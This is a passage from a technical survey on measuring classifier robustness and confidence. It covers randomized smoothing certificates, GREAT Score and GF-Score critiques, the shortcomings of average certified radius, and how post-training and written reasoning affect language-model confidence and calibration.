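This calculation doesn't use softmax confidence. Each prediction counts as one vote whether its confidence is 0.51 or 0.99, so changing the temperature doesn't change the radius. If a network has a confidence of 0.99 on a clean image, but under noise its top class gets only 60% of the votes and the runner-up gets the other 40%, its radius is 0.13. A network with a confidence of 0.60 whose top class gets 99% of the votes has a radius of 1.16.

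Researchers often simplify the formula by assuming that all the remaining votes go to the runner-up. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) explains that this version certifies nothing when the winner has half the votes or fewer. The full formula can still certify a radius in that case. For example, it gives a radius of 0.18 when the winner has a share of 0.45, the runner-up has 0.20, and the noise level is 0.5.

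The smoothing guarantee usually takes 100,000 runs of the network per image, while average confidence takes one. Because the true vote shares are unknown, the calculation uses a cautious estimate with a 0.1% chance of being too high. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the radius cannot exceed about $3.8\sigma$.

Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given length. On ImageNet, they obtained 49% at a radius of 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best noise level for each radius. A change of length 1.0 could alter a single pixel by the full 255 steps, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each. The guarantee reduces accuracy on unaltered images somewhat. The classifier with 49% certified accuracy was right on 67% of unaltered images, and the one with 12% was right on 44%.

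These guarantees apply only to the smoothed classifier. For the original network, the share of noisy copies of an input that it classifies correctly measures probabilistic robustness, and a high share doesn't rule out a successful attack. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods across 229 models and found that adversarial training usually improved accuracy under random changes as well. Training against random changes did not give the same protection against attacks.

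### GREAT Score

Li, Chen and Ho (2023), in *GREAT Score*, try to obtain a guarantee from a network's output probabilities alone. Their score for a model is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\;\max\Big\{ f_{y_i}(x_i) - \max_{k \ne y_i} f_k(x_i),\; 0 \Big\},$$

where $f_k(x_i)$ is the output for class $k$, between 0 and 1, and $y_i$ is the true class. The images are artificial. A generative model, a program that produces new images, makes each one from random numbers and a requested class. Nobody has to label the images, but the score depends on the generator producing realistic images that belong to the classes requested.

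This score is stricter than average confidence because it subtracts the runner-up's probability and counts every error as zero. For the five photographs in the first section, the formula gives 0.91, 1.08 and 0.46 for the correct predictions and zero for the two errors, so the mean is 0.49. Raising confidence in the fourth photograph's wrong label, as the engineer did, would increase average confidence but leave this mean unchanged.

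Li and colleagues describe each image's score as a certified radius. They state in their main theorem that the mean score is a lower bound on the average length of the smallest change that would alter a prediction. But the formula contains no measure of the classifier's sensitivity to such changes, so the mean score can't be a lower bound for every classifier.

The theorem is false as stated. The two-class linear classifier from the previous section, with its margin of 3 and confidence of 0.953, is a counterexample. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, a change of length 0.54 reduces the margin to zero. But the score is 1.25 × (0.953 − 0.047) = 1.13, more than twice that length. If the generator always produced this image, the mean score would also be 1.13, so the counterexample also applies to the mean.

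The proof relies on a limit on how much a function's average over Gaussian noise can change when the centre of the noise moves. In GREAT Score, the noise is the random input to the generator, but the proof applies the limit to changes in the generated image. The proof also considers adding the same change to every image, whereas an attacker can choose a different change for each.

The experiments are consistent with the claimed bound but can't establish it. On 20 generated images, each image's score was below the length of the change an attack needed. For all 17 CIFAR-10 models that Li and colleagues tested, the mean score was also below the mean length of the change the attack needed. These models came from RobustBench, a public benchmark that ranks models by accuracy under attack. All of them had some resistance to attack, whereas an undefended network can be confident and still very sensitive.

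GREAT Score may still be useful for ranking models quickly. Its rank correlation with RobustBench was 0.66 on the 17 models, while two attack-based rankings, one on real images and one on generated images, correlated at only 0.73 with each other. But this version of GREAT Score applies a sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, to each logit separately instead of using softmax.

Li and colleagues tried four ways of turning logits into outputs. They tuned the temperature of each so that the scores ranked the models as closely as possible to the ranking produced by an attack on the generated images. They call this step calibration, though it does not involve matching confidence to the frequency of correct predictions.

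| Output function | Rank correlation with RobustBench |
|---|---|
| Softmax | −0.50 |
| Sigmoid applied after softmax | −0.25 |
| Sigmoid | 0.71 |
| Softmax applied after sigmoid | 0.90 |

With plain softmax, the version closest to average confidence, the more robust models tended to have lower scores. This is a reason not to rank models by softmax margins, although softmax did better on ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.8 across five models. The best result on CIFAR-10 required an unusual output function. It also required tuning with attack results, which removes much of the advantage of a score that needs no attacks.

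*GF-Score* (Shah, Visavadiya and Padala, 2026) replaces the attack results with clean accuracy, choosing the temperature at which the scores best match a ranking of the models by accuracy on unaltered images. The paper reports a rank correlation with RobustBench of 0.871 on CIFAR-10 and 1.000 on the five ImageNet models. Because the method tunes the scores to follow clean accuracy, a high correlation may provide little information beyond clean accuracy itself.

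The CIFAR-10 figure also doesn't match the paper's own results. The tuned scores listed for the 17 models have a rank correlation of about 0.52 with the RobustBench accuracies listed beside them, lower than the 0.66 without tuning. Changing the temperature can also reverse the order of two models. At a temperature of 1, Augustin2020 scores 0.488 and Rony2019 scores 0.222. At the tuned temperature of 2.70, they score 0.304 and 0.324, even though Augustin2020 is more accurate under attack.

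### What a mean can hide

Shah and colleagues' main addition is a separate score for each class. The overall score is the mean of these scores, weighted by the number of images in each class. On CIFAR-10, cats had the lowest score in 13 of the 17 models. Augustin2020 scored 0.488 overall, but 0.652 on cars and 0.218 on cats. Two ImageNet models scored 0.360 and 0.280 overall, but each scored 0.000 on at least one class. The overall score alone would not show a user that the model had failed on an entire class.

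Averaging has the same effect on radii that carry a guarantee. Studies of randomised smoothing often report the average certified radius, counting errors as zero. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) compare two classifiers on a problem with two equally common classes. One always predicts the first class, so all its votes agree and it is right on half of the inputs. The other is right on every input, with 90% of its votes going to the correct class. With a noise level of 1 and 100,000 votes per input, the average radius is about 1.9 for the constant classifier and about 1.3 for the other.

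The ranking can also depend on the number of votes. The constant classifier has the higher average with 50 or 200 votes per input, but the other classifier does with 100. More votes allow larger radii for unanimous predictions, and these radii weigh heavily in the average. At a noise level of 1, raising an input's vote share from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to the average as raising another input's radius from 0 to 0.76.

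Sun and colleagues exploited this by focusing a CIFAR-10 network's training on easy images, partly by discarding the hard ones. The table compares their method with ordinary training on noisy images, at a noise level of 0.5. The last five columns give certified accuracy in percent at each radius.

| Training | Average radius | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training with noise | 0.562 | 68.7 | 57.6 | 45.7 | 23.7 | 9.4 |
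| Concentrating on easy images | 0.760 | 59.3 | 54.8 | 49.6 | 38.9 | 29.0 |

The second network's average radius is 35% larger, but it classifies fewer images correctly and has lower certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25. The first network is therefore better for someone who needs protection only against changes up to that length, while the second is better for protection up to a length of 1.0. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at several radii, which lets readers see this difference.

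Each image either counts toward certified accuracy at a given radius or doesn't, so very large radii on easy images can't compensate for failures on hard ones. In the two-class example, certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 is 50% for the constant classifier and 100% for the other. A ten-class model with 90% certified accuracy could still fail on every image of cats, so it is more informative to report certified accuracy for each class as well.

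## Average confidence in language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it applies softmax to the logits of every token in its vocabulary, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens. It is therefore a classifier whose classes are tokens, but most of them do not answer the user's question, so computing its average confidence first requires deciding what counts as a class.

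### Letters, tokens and whole answers

Suppose a test asks which planet has the shortest year and offers A (Venus), B (Mercury), C (Mars) and D (Earth). The table gives made-up probabilities for the first token of the model's reply.

| First token | Probability | Share among the four letters |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.40 | – |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| A | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.08 |
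| All other tokens together | 0.10 | – |

The most likely token has a probability of 0.40, but it only begins a sentence. The most likely letter has a probability of 0.30. Dividing that by the total for the four letters, 0.50, gives 0.60. Fu, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Large Language Model Capabilities without Labeled Test Data*, use this last figure as the confidence:

$$c(x) = \frac{p_{\hat y}}{\sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} p_y},$$

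where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of allowed answers and $\hat y$ the most likely of them.

If an instruction to reply with a single letter doubled the probability of all four letters, the raw confidence in B would rise from 0.30 to 0.60, while the renormalised confidence would stay at 0.60. Renormalising removes the effect of the reply's format, but it also hides cases in which the model gives the four letters a total probability of only 0.01.

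When a question has no answer options, the natural choice of class is the whole answer, whose probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product shrinks as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.90 and a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.60. The geometric mean of the token probabilities is 0.95 for both.

A language model's confidence also depends on how many ways it might word the same answer. Suppose the model writes "Mercury" with probability 0.45, "It is Mercury" with 0.25, "The planet Mercury" with 0.10 and "Venus" with 0.20. Its most likely answer has a probability of 0.45, although it names the right planet 80% of the time. A model with the same knowledge that always used the single word would have a confidence of 0.80. One remedy is semantic entropy, which *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk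 and Smith, 2026) describes briefly. The method samples several answers, uses a second model to group those that mean the same thing, and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups.

### Estimating accuracy on a new task

Fu and colleagues tested how well average confidence estimates accuracy on tasks for which the user has no labels. They used two sizes each of OPT and LLaMA, which are base models, trained only to predict text. Each prompt contained a few solved examples followed by a new question. The multiple-choice tasks came from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, and from the CrossFit collection.

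They also trained their own estimator, which predicts a model's accuracy on a task from the percentiles of its confidence on that task. It learned this relation from other tasks with labels. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points, and the results for the trained estimator are from its tree-based version. ATC is the thresholding method that did best on shifted images.

| Model and tasks | Accuracy (%) | Average confidence | After temperature scaling | ATC | Mean accuracy on other tasks | Trained estimator |
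|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, MMLU | 26.7 | 8.4 | 3.9 | 24.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| OPT-13B, MMLU | 26.8 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 24.7 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, MMLU | 31.1 | 5.5 | 5.6 | 20.3 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 45.5 | 5.1 | 14.1 | 20.5 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| OPT-6.7B, CrossFit | 33.2 | 13.4 | 4.6 | 37.6 | 10.7 | 2.6 |
| OPT-13B, CrossFit | 33.7 | 7.1 | 2.7 | 29.4 | 11.5 | 2.5 |
| LLaMA-7B, CrossFit | 39.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 34.7 | 10.3 | 5.2 |
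| LLaMA-13B, CrossFit | 50.3 | 8.6 | 14.0 | 24.1 | 11.4 | 11.5 |

The trained estimator beat average confidence in seven of the eight rows. The OPT results on MMLU are weak evidence for either method, because these models did little better than the 25% accuracy expected from guessing among four options. The best method there was to assume that accuracy on a new subject equals the mean on the others. The LLaMA-13B rows are more informative. Average confidence was off by 5.1 points on MMLU, about half the error of assuming the mean, so it carries information about how hard a task is for the model.

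Methods that improve the estimate for image classifiers were unreliable for language models. Fu and colleagues chose a single temperature to suit the average confidence on the labelled tasks. This reduced the error for both OPT models but nearly tripled it for LLaMA-13B on MMLU. ATC was by far the worst method in every row, possibly because a weak model's confidences are close together, so a small overall shift between two tasks moves many questions across the threshold.

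The estimator predicted accuracy well but was again a poor guide to choosing between options. When Fu and colleagues used it to pick a prompt for each task, the chosen prompts achieved on average only 15.6% of the improvement over a typical prompt that the best prompt would have given. They could not use average confidence for open-ended questions, because they scored written answers by the negative logarithm of their probability, which has no upper limit and can't be read as an accuracy.

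In *Entropy Sentinel*, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro (2026) also study open-ended answers, but with newer models. They gave nine models of 3 to 20 billion parameters questions from ten mathematics and science tests, and calculated the entropy, or spread, of the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens at each step of every response. They trained a classifier on two of the tests and used it to estimate accuracy on the other eight. The mean error ranged from 3 to 15 points across models when one training test was very easy and the other very hard, and from 9 to 19 points when both were of medium difficulty.

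They also tried ATC with single scores. Thresholding the highest entropy in a response gave a median error of 8 points. Thresholding the average negative log-probability of its tokens, which is more similar to average confidence, gave 17. If accuracy is about 0.5, estimating it from 25 labelled answers would give an error of about 8 points, and six answers would be enough to match the error of 17.

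Incorrect responses can have a higher average token probability than correct ones. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro compared pairs of correct and incorrect responses from GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The incorrect response had the higher average in two thirds of the pairs. Adding up the negative log-probabilities instead of averaging them gave an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting errors. The sum grows with the length of the response, so it may detect errors partly because longer responses are wrong more often. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) reports that length explains much of what a popular confidence filter for written reasoning detects.

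### Training that raises confidence more than accuracy

After a model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and produce answers people prefer. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) is the usual early reference for how this post-training affects confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it for the finding that such training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy.

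Newer models show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models on MMLU, measuring confidence by the probabilities of the answer letters. The instruction-tuned versions received the questions in the usual chat format.

| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, tuned (%) | ECE, base (points) | ECE, tuned (points) |
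|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 62.8 | 69.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74.0 | 79.3 | 5.7 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 67.7 | 73.0 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81.4 | 83.2 | 4.0 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49.5 | 58.1 | 6.2 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73.0 | 74.5 | 10.3 | 24.5 |

On average, accuracy rose by about 5 points and ECE by 15.8. Most of the ECE increase, 13.1 points, appeared even when the tuned models received the questions without the chat format.

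Gemma 3 (4B) is the extreme case, with a Brier score of 0.416 after tuning. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe their scores as covering the probabilities of all four options, but a score calculated that way could not exceed about 0.36 at this model's accuracy of 0.58. The published scores therefore appear to cover only the top answer. If so, the model's average confidence was close to 1, and it would rank at or near the top of the six models by average confidence despite being the least accurate.

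The training objective suggests why this happens. Log loss, which base models minimise, rewards a model for reporting the true probabilities. Training by reward does not. Suppose one answer to a question has a 70% chance of being right and another has 30%, and the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gives the first answer with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.$$

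If a training objective is highest when the most likely answer has probability $p = 1$, training can push confidence from 0.7 to 1 without changing that answer. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) is consistent with this. It compares three versions of one Mistral model and finds that the base version and a version trained on example answers are better calibrated than one further trained on preferences between answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) likewise reports that confidence rises and over-confidence worsens when developers reward models for verifiably correct answers.

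This damage to calibration can be avoided or reversed. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further training on example answers lowered a Qwen3 model's expected calibration error (ECE) to 0.034. Further reward training also lowered ECE slightly, to 0.135, because the model became more accurate. A difference in average confidence between two language models may therefore reflect how their developers trained them more than how well they answer.

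### Confidence after written reasoning

Many models now write out their reasoning before answering, which changes what the probability of the answer means. If a model writes in its reasoning that 17 plus 26 is 42, the probability of "42" as the final answer will then be close to 1. That probability shows how well the answer follows from the preceding text, so it can be high even when the text contains a mistake.

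Welch and colleagues measured this effect in open models that answer questions about images. On MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems, asking one Qwen3 model to reason first raised its accuracy from 63.6% to 70.4% but made the answer's probability worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random, the probability's score fell from 0.43 to 0.22. For a version trained to reason, accuracy was 80.3% and the score was 0.01. For InternVL3-9B, reasoning barely changed accuracy on the same problems but increased expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.047 to 0.200.

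To test the explanation, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 responses whose reasoning mentioned the final answer. They masked every mention and recalculated the answer's probability without changing the answer. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. Mentions of the answer therefore account for much of the lost information, at least on that set of short factual questions.

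The length of the reasoning does not explain the rise in confidence. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) uses an assumed model of reasoning to predict that stated confidence should grow with length even if accuracy doesn't. But Welch and colleagues measured lower confidence when reasoning was longer, perhaps because models write more on harder questions.

Agreement between repeated answers performed better. If seven out of ten sampled responses reach the same answer, the agreement is 0.7, regardless of the model's confidence in each response. On MathVista, the ranking score for agreement rose from 0.35 without reasoning to 0.68 with it. The method needs several full responses per question, and it also has the scale problem. Sampling at a very low temperature makes a model repeat its most likely response, which pushes agreement towards 1 whether or not the answer is right.

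### Confidence in words

Repeated sampling is also useful when a provider withholds the probabilities. Memoli Buffa and Del Corro report that most services for running models expose the probabilities of the top few tokens, with commercial services exposing at most 20. But *Mapping the Course for Prompt-based Structured Prediction* (2025) notes that these probabilities are unavailable for many proprietary models, and *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) gives GPT-5 as an example. Both papers therefore ask the model to rate its own confidence, the first from 0 to 100 and the second from 1 to 5.

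When a language model generates a confidence such as 90% as text, that number need not match the probability that softmax gives to the answer, so averaging such numbers does not give average maximum softmax confidence. Evidence is mixed on which is better calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite earlier work in which tuned models' stated confidence was better calibrated than their softmax probabilities. In their own tests, they presented the four answer options one at a time and asked the model to judge whether each was correct. For every model, base or tuned, the stated percentages were worse calibrated, with a higher ECE than the softmax probability of the reply "true".

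Stated confidence also depends on who appears to have given the answer. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the user's message to the model's own, the average stated percentage rose by 18 points and the probability of "true" rose by 16, although the answer's correctness had not changed.

Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025), in *ConfProBench*, build a robustness score from stated confidence. They test models as judges of worked solutions to science problems. For each step, the judge states a probability $p$ that the step is correct, and its confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$. Zhou and colleagues then replace words with synonyms, rearrange sentences or alter images without changing the meaning, and ask again. The score is

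$$\mathrm{CRS} = 0.4(1-R) + 0.4(1-5M) + 0.2(1-5S),$$

where $R$ is the share of steps on which confidence changes by more than 0.01, $M$ is the average size of those changes, and $S$ is the share on which it changes by more than 0.2.

A judge with constant confidence has no changes to average, so if $M$ counts as zero, it gets the maximum score of 1. This can happen even when its verdicts contradict each other, because a judge that switches between $p = 0.9$ and $p = 0.1$ has a confidence of 0.9 each time.

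Zhou and colleagues add two other scores, partly to catch such failures. One measures how much lower $p$ is on wrong steps than on correct ones. The other combines ECE with the difference in ECE between correct and wrong steps. On a scale of 100, the small model Qwen2.5-VL-3B scored higher than Gemini-2.5-flash for robustness (74.7 versus 63.1) but much lower for sensitivity to errors (3.2 versus 48.3).

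Averaging the three scores can again reward a judge that states the same confidence for every step. If 80% of the steps are correct and a judge states $p = 0.8$ for every one, it scores 100 for robustness, 0 for sensitivity and 70 for calibration, an average of 56.7. The best of the 14 models that Zhou and colleagues tested, Gemini-2.5-flash, averaged 53.3.
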